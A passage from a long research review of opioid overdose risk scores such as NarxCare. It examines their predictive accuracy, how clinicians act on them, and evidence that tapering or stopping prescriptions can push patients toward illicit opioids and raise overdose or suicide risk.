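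STORM's label is also broader than NarxCare's, so two patients with the same percentage may need different help, one for opioid use and the other for suicidal thoughts. McElfresh and colleagues note that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. They found no public analysis of this kind for NarxCare.

### Why rare outcomes produce false alarms

Suppose that 300 of 100,000 patients will overdose in the next year, and that a score has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. Such a score would typically have an AUC of about 0.88, which is good discrimination. It flags 240 of the 300 patients who will overdose. It also flags 20 percent of the other 99,700, or 19,940 people, so only 1 in 84 flagged patients will overdose.

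In general, where the rate is the share of all patients who will have the outcome:

precision = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, specificity would have to rise from 80 to about 99.8 percent with no loss of sensitivity. The problem is worse for NarxCare because it predicts overdose deaths, which are rarer than overdoses. If 1 in 1,000 patients died of an overdose each year, version 2's results in the second state imply that about 1 in 360 flagged patients would die.

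How much these errors matter depends on the response. Offering naloxone to 84 people to reach one who will overdose is cheap and safe, but refusing opioids to all 84 could leave most of them in pain or withdrawal.

Tseregounis, Shin and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with a well-built model in *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model*. They took a transparent logistic regression developed on California's prescription database, adjusted its calibration, and applied it to patients in Kentucky who had not recently taken opioids. It predicted which of them would become long-term users with an AUC of 0.92, close to the 0.93 of the best machine learning model fitted to Kentucky's own data. But only about 3 percent of patients became long-term users, and the precision of all the models was between 15 and 19 percent. (Their label depends directly on prescribing,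 so doctors who responded to the prediction by stopping opioids would prevent the outcome by definition.)

### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have tested how well several scores predict outcomes. Their studies do not measure the effect of showing the scores to doctors, or of laws that require doctors to check the prescription monitoring database.

NarxCare also displays three Narx Scores, for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, which are the subject of the study that Bamboo Health promotes most. The scores are calculated without data on deaths or other outcomes. The software ranks a patient against others in the state's database on doses, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions, then averages the ranks, giving doses half the weight. The number of active prescriptions becomes the last digit, so an average of 63 and two active prescriptions give a score of 632.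 Because the scores are based on ranks, a patient's score could rise on an unchanged dose if doctors prescribe less to everyone else and the company updates its reference tables.

Researchers in a National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) clinical trials network compared the opioid score with the WHO ASSIST, an interview in which people report their own drug use. They recruited 1,523 people picking up opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana and concluded that the score works as an initial screening tool. The company, Bamboo Health, announced the result in *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk*.

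Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, read the same results less favourably. The score had a false positive rate of 17 percent and a false negative rate of 13 percent. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. Those most likely to have a misleadingly high score included people with severe pain and people who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. Buonora and colleagues also object that the interview measures drug use, not overdose. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the Overdose Risk Score. According to McElfresh and colleagues, the three studies that examined that score found it somewhat predictive, but only about as good as simple warning signs.

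Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI*, tried to rebuild version 1 from its published inputs. They used California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims, and tested neural networks and other methods as well as logistic regression. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against the company's reported 0.75. They suggest that NarxCare may depend on undisclosed inputs or data processing, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data. They also caution that their models predicted different outcomes from NarxCare's. With California's database, which contains no diagnoses, they predicted who would receive medication for opioid use disorder. With the claims data, they predicted diagnoses of opioid-related harm.

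Different base rates explain most of the gap in precision, without assuming anything undisclosed in the original model. Version 1's precision of 0.75, like the 77 percent reported for version 2, holds only when as many patients died as lived. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 1 percent of the California patients and one in nine of the insurance patients had the outcome. At those rates, the company's sensitivity (57 percent) and specificity (81 percent) would give a precision of 0.03 for the California patients and 0.27 for the insurance patients, both within the rebuilt models' range. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rebuilt models were worse than the original.

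The largest of these tests evaluated a score from Epic, the company behind the MyChart patient records software. In *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Within twelve months, 2,362 of them received that diagnosis or had an overdose. The score had flagged 185 of these patients, a sensitivity of 7.8 percent, along with 2,480 patients who had neither outcome. Its precision was 6.9 percent, about twenty times the rate of these outcomes among all patients. The score ranked patients fairly well (AUC 0.815), but its cutoff for high risk was so strict that only 0.4 percent of patients exceeded it.

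The paper's abstract does not report whether doctors could see the scores. If they could, these results are harder to interpret, because some apparent false alarms may have been events that good care prevented. A high score may also have led doctors to look for opioid use disorder and diagnose it. Because that diagnosis counted as an event, the score would then have helped produce the outcome it predicted. Prevention is unlikely to explain the low sensitivity, however. For the true sensitivity to be 50 percent, doctors would have to have prevented events in 1,992 of the 2,480 patients who looked like false alarms.

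In Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Stephanie Hooker, the study's lead author, points out that the model cannot predict overdoses among people already diagnosed with opioid use disorder. It excludes them because a diagnosis is one of the outcomes it predicts. Filter also reports that the model's training data date from 2015 to 2018, before much of the recent change in the drug supply.

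### The dispute over what the score is for

Bamboo Health now denies that its score predicts overdose. In its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, the company rejects a comparison with credit scores because it says credit scores are predictive, and it states that nobody should give or refuse a drug solely because of what NarxCare shows.

The company used to describe the score differently. Its *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), published under its former name, Appriss Health, listed the Overdose Risk Score among its "Predictive Risk Scores." In 2023 the company still called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *OARRS Non-Fatal Drug Overdose Indicator* gives prescribers much the same description and adds that the score does not account for any earlier non-fatal overdose.

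Critics reply that the company has also advised doctors on what to do. McElfresh and colleagues point out that its marketing presented the score as a way to raise awareness, while its user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of the score. Similarly, Appriss Health's *Explain these Narx Scores* (2019) recommends that a worrying score lead to "a discussion, not a decision", but for scores above 650 it suggests that clinicians consider tapering the dose or restricting the patient to one pharmacy. It ties each step to a pattern in the record, such as overlapping prescriptions. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) offers help identifying patients who need a "dose taper and/or naloxone", but also states that the Overdose Risk Score gives no treatment directive.

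The score can create a feedback loop whether or not the company calls it a prediction, because the developers fitted it to deaths and it can change outcomes whenever someone acts on it. A doctor or pharmacist can follow the warning against relying on the score alone and still let it sway a decision they justify on other grounds. Kabella and colleagues report that a senior pharmacy director, testifying in opioid litigation in 2021, feared that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions from the number.

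The wording may matter more to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Federal law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. According to Wang and colleagues, software that gives a risk score or probability for a disease or condition fails the third criterion under the FDA's 2026 guidance, so it is a device. On that reading, the Overdose Risk Score needs FDA oversight unless the agency accepts that it measures how closely a patient resembles people who died rather than the patient's risk. Clinicians continue to use NarxCare, which has not gone through the FDA's premarket review.

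## What clinicians do with a score, and what happens to patients who lose their prescription

An overdose risk score can change outcomes only if it changes what someone does. Most of the evidence on such changes concerns lookups in prescription databases, and much of it relies on clinicians' own reports of what they did after a lookup.

### After a lookup

Around 2014, before the Overdose Risk Score existed, researchers surveyed doctors in Oregon about the state's prescription database. *Most Doctors Registered to Use Prescription Database Check it When They Suspect Abuse*, a news summary of the survey, reports that 54 percent of registered doctors had referred a patient for mental health or substance use treatment after checking it. Thirty-six percent sometimes discharged patients from the practice because of what they found. Almost all discussed worrying records with the patient. Patients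 often reacted with denial or anger, and only occasionally asked for help with drug dependence.

A referral may lower a patient's risk of overdose, and a dismissal may raise it. If a score prompted the same mix of responses, its predictions would be self-negating in some practices and self-fulfilling in others.

A larger survey had similar results. In 2021 the National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency, asked office-based physicians what they had done as a result of using a prescription database. About 58 percent had reduced or stopped a patient's controlled drugs, 28 percent had referred a patient for further treatment, and 13 percent had prescribed naloxone. Some of these physicians had probably seen NarxCare's scores next to the record, and the survey question did not separate the two. Surgeons cut prescriptions about as often as primary care doctors, but only 2 percent of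 surgeons had prescribed naloxone, compared with 18 percent in primary care. The same score could therefore have different effects in a surgical clinic and in a family practice.

Some clinicians prescribe more opioids after checking a prescription database. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that 53 percent of 2,877 prescribers reduced their opioid prescribing after using a database. But in studies that asked about increases, 37 percent of 840 prescribers reported one. In *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a review of qualitative research, providers felt that databases and urine tests made them more willing to prescribe and more confident about stopping, which may partly explain the increases. One described a patient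 whose urine contained morphine but none of the oxycodone he was supposed to be taking. The provider suspected heroin use and stopped prescribing the oxycodone.

These clinicians were all describing their own behaviour, and they may have misremembered it or left out what embarrassed them. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, Picco, Xia and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a randomised experiment that gave pharmacists written cases with varying details. Alerts from a monitoring database changed the pharmacists' stated willingness to supply an opioid by a meaningful amount, even relative to established clinical risk factors. Signs of economic disadvantage also made them less willing. This is good evidence that an alert can cause a refusal in a hypothetical case, but pharmacists may act differently when the patient is real and in withdrawal.

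Most people who answered a survey in New South Wales had never heard of the state's monitoring system and thought it had made little difference to their care, according to *Healthcare consumers' perceptions and experiences of an Australian prescription drug monitoring program*. The paper also cites an American survey in which 90 percent of patients reported no effect. The written comments were much more negative, and some described losing access to treatment or avoiding care altogether. These results fit the clinicians' accounts if a small share of patients bears most of the consequences.

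### What the duty to check changes

A law that requires doctors to check a database may have less effect than its wording suggests. Minnesota requires opioid prescribers to hold an account and, in most cases, to search the database before prescribing, but it has limited power to enforce this. *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers* examined the state's records for 2023 and found that 4 in 10 opioid prescribers, who accounted for 32 percent of opioid prescriptions filled, never searched. Even among the tenth who prescribed most, 8 percent never searched. Comparing prescribing before and after such a law therefore underestimates the effect of checking on the doctors who did it, because it averages them with many who ignored the law.

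Doses fell while states were tightening their rules. In *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019) followed 100,031 insured patients who had taken a steady dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year. The share whose dose then fell by at least 15 percent within about seven months rose from 10.5 percent in 2008 to 13.7 percent in 2015 and 22.4 percent in 2017. In nearly a fifth of these tapers, the dose at some point fell by more than 40 percent a month, faster than the CDC then recommended.

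It is hard to say how much of this came from monitoring laws, because the sharpest rise followed the CDC's 2016 prescribing guideline, which advised doctors to avoid doses of 90 MME or more. Fenton and colleagues mention database requirements only as a possible further cause. After adjustment for dose, illness and other characteristics, Black patients were 4 percent more likely than white patients to have their dose tapered, and women were 13 percent more likely than men. The difference by dose was much larger. Patients taking at least 300 MME a day were about two and a half times as likely to face a taper as those taking 50 to 89.

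### A patient's score as a risk to the doctor

*Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that doctors have little choice but to take monitoring data seriously, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses it to look for clinicians who prescribe too much. Those clinicians can lose their permission to prescribe controlled drugs or go to prison.

These pressures encourage doctors to refuse prescriptions. A doctor who keeps prescribing to a patient with an alarming record adds entries to the database that an investigator can question. If the doctor refuses and the patient dies of a fentanyl overdose six months later, the database holds no prescription from those months to question.

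*Dosing Discrimination* goes further and says research demonstrates that risk scores coerce clinicians into forced tapers and abandoning patients. The surveys above do not support a claim that strong. They show that many doctors cut doses and some dismiss patients after a lookup, but they did not test whether a score or fear of the DEA caused those decisions.

*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnography of NarxCare, studied the scores themselves through interviews with clinicians, observation in clinics and examination of the software. It found that physicians felt their reputations and careers were tied to the scores of the patients they treated. A single number came to represent the patient's risk of overdose, the doctor's liability and harm to society. Some clinicians refused to use the scores and others adapted them to their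 own way of working, but neither group could avoid them completely.

An ethnography can explain why a doctor might act on a score, but it cannot measure how many prescriptions change. The explanation still matters because a more accurate prediction of overdose may not improve doctors' decisions if they refuse high-scoring patients to protect themselves.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

The clearest evidence that on-screen advice changes prescriptions comes from a scheme to sell opioids. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the electronic health record software that Practice Fusion supplied to doctors contained an alert about pain treatment. Practice Fusion had negotiated the alert with the drug manufacturer Purdue Pharma to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids. The alert was presented as medical guidance, and doctors had no indication that it wasn't neutral.

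Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, compared physicians who adopted Practice Fusion in 2011 with physicians in the same federal incentive programme who chose other software. The two groups' prescribing of long-acting opioids did not differ significantly before 2015. While the alert was active, Practice Fusion users made 5.9 percent more claims for these drugs than the comparison group. From 2019 to 2021, after the company removed the alert, they made 11.6 percent more.

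Li and Zhou conclude that the effect persisted because the alert had changed doctors' habits, rather than because it had left them with dependent patients who kept asking for prescriptions. The number of patients receiving long-acting opioids had risen, but the amount per patient had not. The effect was also about as large among physicians who had moved or changed employers, and who therefore had new patients. It was smaller among physicians with more experience of the drugs and in states where Practice Fusion's 2020 legal settlement had attracted more attention. State monitoring programs and limits on supply did not noticeably reduce it.

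The comparison isn't randomised, and doctors who chose Practice Fusion may have differed from others in ways that mattered only later. But they chose it five years before the alert appeared, so they can't have chosen it for its advice on opioids. A more serious limitation here is that the alert recommended treatment, whereas NarxCare displays a number and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Together with the Australian experiment, in which alerts led pharmacists to refuse to dispense, the case shows that on-screen prompts can make clinicians more or less likely to supply opioids, but not how strongly a risk score would affect their decisions.

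The persistence is also evidence against the assumption that the distribution of outcomes depends only on the current model, since prescriptions written in 2021 depended on an alert that the company had removed two years earlier. A hospital that switched off a score to measure its effect might therefore see little change in what its doctors did, and wrongly conclude that the score had never influenced them.

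### After the dose falls

Studies of the next step, the patient's response, test neither lookups nor scores. They follow patients whose doses fell for any reason, and they usually identify a taper from prescription data, which show the dose but not whether the patient agreed to reduce it. They also provide little evidence about dismissal, because a patient who stops filling prescriptions may or may not still have a doctor. In its guideline, the CDC (2022) cites a study that linked tapering to later termination of care, so the two may often occur together.

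Alicia Agnoli and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, studied insurance records for 113,618 patients on stable doses of at least 50 MME a day. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) reports that emergency visits and hospital admissions for overdose, alcohol intoxication or withdrawal were 68 percent more frequent after a taper than in periods before or without one. Mental health crises were twice as frequent. Tracy's *Dose Tapering in Patients Prescribed Long-Term Opioids* (2021) reports 9.3 overdose or withdrawal events per 100 patients per year after tapering and 5.5 otherwise. Agnoli told Tracy that the data could not distinguish forced from voluntary tapers, and that unmeasured differences between patients might remain.

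Deaths among veterans suggest a larger danger. In *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020) followed 1,394,102 VHA patients with an opioid prescription, of whom 2,887 died of an overdose or suicide. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death at any given moment between patients who had stopped opioids and patients who had not. The ratio rose with the length of treatment, from 1.67 for patients treated for 30 days or less to 6.77 for those treated for more than 400 days. Death rates rose immediately after patients either started or stopped opioids. After patients stopped, the rates then declined over about three to twelve months.

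The absolute risk was much less dramatic than the ratios. In slides on the study, Oliva and Trafton (2023, *Data and Design*) give a death rate over the first 25 days of 104 per 100,000, or about 1 in 960, for the patients treated longest.

Oliva and Trafton expected the comparison to make stopping look safer than it is, because many people stop opioids when an injury heals, but they found the opposite. The patients who stopped had also been taking lower doses on average, and slightly fewer of them had mental health diagnoses. None of this explains why they stopped, and according to the slides, the study does not test whether stopping caused the deaths.

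### Patients who were already in danger

The most important alternative explanation is confounding by indication, which arises when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. A doctor who learns that a patient has overdosed, or has begun buying pills, may cut the dose. If the patient dies a month later, the records show a taper followed by a death, even though the patient was already in danger before the taper.

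Doctors do behave this way. In their 2019 study of tapering, Fenton and colleagues found that patients who had been to hospital for an overdose in the previous 90 days were 36 percent more likely to have their dose reduced, and that their maximum rate of reduction was 4.5 percentage points a month higher. Agnoli and colleagues' finding that faster tapers carry more risk is therefore open to the same objection as their main result. *Unsupervised machine learning identifies opioid taper reversal patterns in a longitudinal cohort* also acknowledges that traits missing from the data may determine whether a physician tapers slowly or quickly.

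A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a 5 percent risk of overdose, the rest have a 1 percent risk, and tapering has no effect on anyone. Doctors taper 40 percent of the high-risk patients, whom they can recognize, and 15 percent of the others. The tapered group then has an overdose rate of 1.9 percent, against 1.3 percent for everyone else. An analyst who can't tell which patients were high-risk would find that tapering appears to raise the risk of overdose by almost half.

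A score in everyday use would make this worse, because doctors would choose patients for tapers based on their predicted risk. Analysts could adjust for the score if it was recorded, but not for whatever else the doctor noticed. In *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, Dhillon, Gou and colleagues found 15 observational studies of tapering, with 826,726 participants in all. They judged that 10 of the studies had adjusted appropriately, though even those could adjust only for what was in their data.

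In *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the problem by imitating a randomised trial. They used insurance claims for 199,836 people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for six months, and excluded anyone with signs of opioid misuse, such as a diagnosis of addiction, repeated early refills or more than three prescribers. They then compared keeping the dose stable, tapering it, and stopping it abruptly.

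Such comparisons are difficult because a taper takes time to recognise. If researchers count someone as tapered only after two months of lower doses, everyone in the tapered group must have survived those months, which makes tapering look safer than it is. To address this, Larochelle and colleagues entered three copies of every patient, one under each strategy, and dropped a copy when the patient's actual dose departed from its strategy. They then gave extra weight to patients who resembled those dropped.

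After 11 months, an estimated 0.96 percent of patients on a stable dose had experienced an opioid overdose or a suicide event (suicidal thoughts or an attempt), compared with 1.10 percent of those whose dose was tapering. That is about one additional event for every 670 patients tapered. The estimate for abrupt discontinuation was higher, at 1.28 percent, but few patients stopped abruptly and the difference from a stable dose could have been due to chance. The harm from tapering appeared only at higher doses:

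| Daily dose before the change | Overdose or suicide event, stable dose | Overdose or suicide event, tapered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–89 MME | 0.69% | 0.62% |
| 90–199 MME | 1.02% | 1.23% |
| 200 MME or more | 1.25% | 1.64% |

This pattern is a concern because a high score can prompt doctors to taper. Version 1 of the Overdose Risk Score weights opioid dose most heavily, so a doctor who tapered the highest-scoring patients would taper many of those for whom tapering appears most dangerous.

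Larochelle and colleagues found a 15 percent relative increase, far below the earlier estimates. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Agnoli and colleagues' 68 percent includes withdrawal, which a fast taper can cause directly. Larochelle and colleagues put the increase for overdose alone in that study at about 30 percent. They attribute much of the remaining difference from earlier work to confounding and other biases. That is plausible, but they also studied lower-risk patients. Losing a prescription may do more harm to people with many prescribers or signs of addiction, who are also the people a risk score is most likely to flag. Larochelle and colleagues' study, which has the strongest design, therefore provides the least evidence about these patients. It also missed anyone who died without reaching medical care.

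Another way to handle confounding is to compare patients with themselves. In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared 19,377 patients' outcomes before each taper with their outcomes one to two years after it began. Overdoses rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per 100 patients per year, and mental health crises from 3.0 to 4.4, although the researchers had expected the risk to have fallen by then.

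This design removes the influence of anything fixed about a patient, such as a long history of depression, but not of a divorce or relapse that led to the taper. The comparison also favored the first period, because patients entered the study only after a year on a steady dose, and people in crisis rarely stay on one. The street supply may also have been more dangerous by the later period. Fenton and colleagues checked their result against patients who had not tapered, and still found a higher risk after tapers.

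Their results by final dose make it harder to conclude that losing opioids by itself causes overdoses. Patients who had stopped completely had an overdose rate 0.86 times their earlier rate, a difference that could have been due to chance. For patients whose dose had returned nearly to its original level, the ratio was 1.93. A failed taper may be more dangerous than a completed one, perhaps because the patient's tolerance has fallen by the time the dose goes back up. It is equally possible that doctors restored the dose of patients who were doing badly.

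### Newer results that point the other way

Two studies from 2025 found fewer overdoses after dose reductions. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed 12,866 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, an insurer and care provider, who had recently begun long-term opioid treatment at 50 MME a day or more. Those whose doses began to fall within three months had about half the overdose risk of the others over the following year (hazard ratio 0.52).

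Only 75 people overdosed, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and doctors may have chosen to taper patients who were recovering well. If the effect is real, the likely explanations are that these patients had been on high doses for months rather than years, and that Kaiser ran a programme to support people who were reducing their opioids. Neither applies when a doctor in an ordinary practice sees a score and refuses to prescribe to a long-term patient.

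The other study, *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality Among Older Adults* (Yang, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025), used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. It compared patients who had overdosed or died of any cause with similar patients who had not. A rapid taper in the preceding four months was associated with 26 percent lower odds of overdose but 28 percent higher odds of death. A dose increase was associated with higher odds of both.

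Lower overdose risk and higher mortality can both be true, since people die of other causes, including suicide. The combination could also arise because the study identified overdoses from medical claims, so someone who took fentanyl at home and died before an ambulance came could count as a death but not as an overdose. People dying of other illnesses may also fill fewer prescriptions in their last months, which would look like a rapid taper. Yang and colleagues report that their mortality results changed with how they selected patients.

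Earlier research was similarly divided. The CDC guideline describes one study in which stopping opioids for at least three months was associated with about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. A score trained on overdose deaths, as NarxCare's was, would reflect the drop in overdoses but not the rise in suicides.

Together, these studies give no good reason to expect that tapering long-term patients on high doses will make them safer, and moderate reason to fear that it will harm some of them. But the National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) concluded that veterans who started at higher doses, or whose doses increased, were more likely to die. A warning could therefore save a life if it persuades a doctor not to raise a dose, but the same warning could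 lead to a death if it persuades the doctor to withdraw a dose that a patient has taken for years.

### From a displayed score to a lost prescription

None of this evidence measures how displaying a NarxCare score changes what a doctor does. Multiplying the share of doctors who cut doses after a lookup by the average harm from a taper would not reliably estimate the score's effect on patients, since patients who lose a prescription only because of the score may fare better or worse than the average tapered patient. The 2026 ethnography still described knowledge of how such tools shape clinical encounters as scarce.

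The CTN-0138 trial (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2024) should help, although it tests more than a score. The plan is to randomise 80 pharmacies in Ohio, half to a new tool and half to usual care, with about 6,600 patients. The tool uses the opioid Narx Score, not the Overdose Risk Score, and takes its risk thresholds from the earlier study in Ohio and Indiana pharmacies.

When a patient with a moderate or high score comes to fill an opioid prescription, the tool alerts the pharmacist, who asks a short set of questions to confirm the risk. The planned response depends on the answers and does not include refusing to dispense the opioid. If the answers suggest low risk, the pharmacist asks about the patient's pain and gives information on other ways to manage it. Patients at moderate risk get brief counselling and a recommendation to carry naloxone. For those at high risk, the pharmacist contacts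 the patient's primary care provider to discuss treatment, and the patient can receive free naloxone by post.

A positive result would support this whole sequence, including the second check that catches false alarms, but would not show that displaying a score helps on its own. Pharmacists in the comparison group can still consult Ohio's prescription database. The trial had no results when Cochran and colleagues published the protocol in November 2024.

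The planned measure of success is a bigger concern. A patient counts as a success if they move to a lower risk category, based on data from the prescription database, within 180 days of the last intervention. The score reflects only prescriptions, so it can fall because a patient has found a safer way to manage pain or because a doctor has stopped their prescriptions. In the second case, the patient would count as a success even if they were now buying fentanyl.

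## Movement from prescribed to illicit opioids

A person who depends on opioids and loses a prescription also loses a supply of known strength. A dealer may sell them a tablet from someone else's prescription, a bag of heroin or a counterfeit pill containing fentanyl, and the buyer usually can't tell how strong it is. *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain* (Coffin, Rowe and colleagues, 2020) cites research that put the overdose risk of injecting heroin at about three times that of injecting prescription opioids, and the risk of fentanyl at about four times that of heroin. Multiplying these ratios, which come from different studies, gives a very rough twelvefold increase for someone who moves from injecting pills to injecting fentanyl.

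A high overdose risk score could be self-fulfilling if it leads a doctor to stop prescribing opioids and the patient switches to illicit ones. Studies of this substitution examine lost prescriptions, prescription databases, and laws that require doctors to check those databases, but they do not test scores. Some of these laws took effect in states where a database lookup also displayed NarxCare's scores.

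### People who switched

In 2017 and 2018, Coffin and colleagues interviewed 602 patients of San Francisco's public clinics who had taken prescribed opioids for chronic pain for at least three months. Interviewers drew a timeline of each patient's life since 2012, using marriages, jail terms, local news and sports results as landmarks. They then asked how often the patient had used heroin or non-prescribed pain relievers in each quarter. Other staff, who had not seen the answers, collected prescribed doses from medical charts.

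Patients whose prescriptions stopped had 1.57 times the odds of using heroin more often in later quarters as patients whose dose stayed the same (95 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.97). For non-prescribed pain relievers, the odds ratio was 1.75 (1.45 to 2.11). Patients whose dose fell by at least 30 percent but did not reach zero showed no clear increase in heroin use.

Doctors sometimes stop prescribing because a patient is already using heroin, which could also produce an association between stopped prescriptions and heroin use. Coffin and colleagues adjusted for each patient's earlier heroin use, other drug use, emergency visits and database checks, so this explanation is weaker here than in tapering studies that rely on insurance claims. It remains possible because the adjustment would miss a relapse that a patient concealed or misdated.

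Of the 79 patients who used heroin during the study, 70 had used it before. Losing a prescription therefore seems to have led people to return to heroin or use more of it far more often than to try it for the first time. Only five of the 237 patients who lost a prescription at least once reported starting medication for opioid use disorder within a year. The study may understate the harm, because the researchers could interview only people who were still alive.

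Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, describe how people switch from prescription opioids to heroin or fentanyl. They interviewed 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin who used heroin, fentanyl or non-prescribed pain relievers. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 later moved to heroin or fentanyl. This proportion can't be used as an ordinary patient's chance of switching, because the researchers found their first participants through drug treatment and harm reduction services, where people who have switched are common.

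Many participants said doctors had cut them off, often abruptly. One man's doctor found a drug she had not prescribed in his urine test, halved his doses, halved them again a month later, and then stopped prescribing. Another man took buprenorphine to control his withdrawal during a taper, and his doctor ended the prescription when she learned of it. A woman lost her prescription for Percocet (oxycodone with paracetamol) after telling her doctors she was misusing it, and she began buying pills on the street because she couldn't sleep. Only one participant's doctor asked about drug treatment after refusing a prescription. In the first three accounts, the doctors acted after a urine test or an admission by the patient, so these accounts are evidence about discontinuation, not about prescription monitoring lookups.

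Much of the remaining movement to heroin was due to price. The man with the urine test said that when he first bought heroin, a $3 bag was equivalent to a 10 mg Percocet, which sold for $10. Participants linked the high price of pills to doctors' new caution, since fewer prescriptions meant fewer leftover tablets for sale. This scarcity also affected people who had never had a prescription. A doctor's response to one patient's record can therefore change another person's overdose risk, even if no doctor has opened that person's record. A study that follows only patients with scores will miss this effect.

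### Deaths after states began monitoring

Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, looked for substitution at the state level, using differences in when states introduced electronic prescription databases between 1993 and 2018. They therefore tested the databases in general, not only the requirement to check them. The number of people receiving opioids fell by 13 percent while doses and durations stayed the same, so doctors had stopped prescribing to some patients rather than prescribing less to everyone.

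*Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), an NBER summary of the paper, reports that deaths from the class of opioids that includes oxycodone and hydrocodone fell by 7 percent, while deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose by about 14 percent. Total opioid deaths did not change.

Balestra and colleagues also estimated that one person started using heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids. The rate in San Francisco was much lower, at most 1 in 26, which assumes that all nine new heroin users had first lost a prescription. More than a third of the San Francisco group had already used heroin, so fewer people could start. The two figures also measure different things. Balestra and colleagues compared changes in population totals, so some of the new heroin users may have been people who used to buy other patients' pills. NBER's summary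 describes all of them as patients who had lost access, but population totals can't show that.

Results are less consistent for laws that require a check of the monitoring database. Balestra and colleagues report that Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that these laws increased heroin deaths. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, studied 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020 and found 15 percent more opioid deaths after such laws. The increase was 14 percent among white people, 23 percent among Black people and 32 percent among Hispanic people.

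*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of state policy. After states required doctors to check a prescription database, deaths from natural opioids, the category that covers most prescribed pain relievers, fell by about 519 per 300 million people. Lee and colleagues did not report a significant rise in heroin or fentanyl deaths after these mandates. They found more deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl after states first gave doctors access to a database, and more heroin deaths after states began to regulate pain clinics.

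Earlier research mostly found no effect on heroin. Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms*, reviewed 22 studies with data from 1992 to 2014. After adjustment, neither of the two studies of heroin use found an association with monitoring programs, nor did any of the four studies of heroin deaths. One study in the review analyzed states separately and found that heroin treatment admissions rose in ten states after monitoring began, fell in three, and did not change significantly in the other nine. Most of the data predate both fentanyl and the spread of mandates, so the review provides little evidence about the current effects of mandates.

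Some groups appear to have benefited. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) found that mandates reduced measures of opioid misuse. Recovery Research Institute's *Prescription drug monitoring programs reduce opioid prescriptions and overdose for adolescents* summarises a study that found fewer overdoses among adolescents and young adults. Grecu, Dave and Saffer (2019), cited by Balestra and colleagues, found fewer opioid deaths among younger adults. These findings are compatible with substitution of illicit opioids for prescribed ones, because refusing a first prescription may prevent a young person from becoming dependent even if refusals send people who are already dependent to dealers.

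### Two new rules in Victoria

From April 2020, the Australian state of Victoria required doctors to check a monitoring system. Two months later, the national government tightened the conditions for subsidised opioids. In *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, Nielsen, Picco and colleagues (2025) compared patients who had recently received at least two opioid prescriptions with similar patients who had received none.

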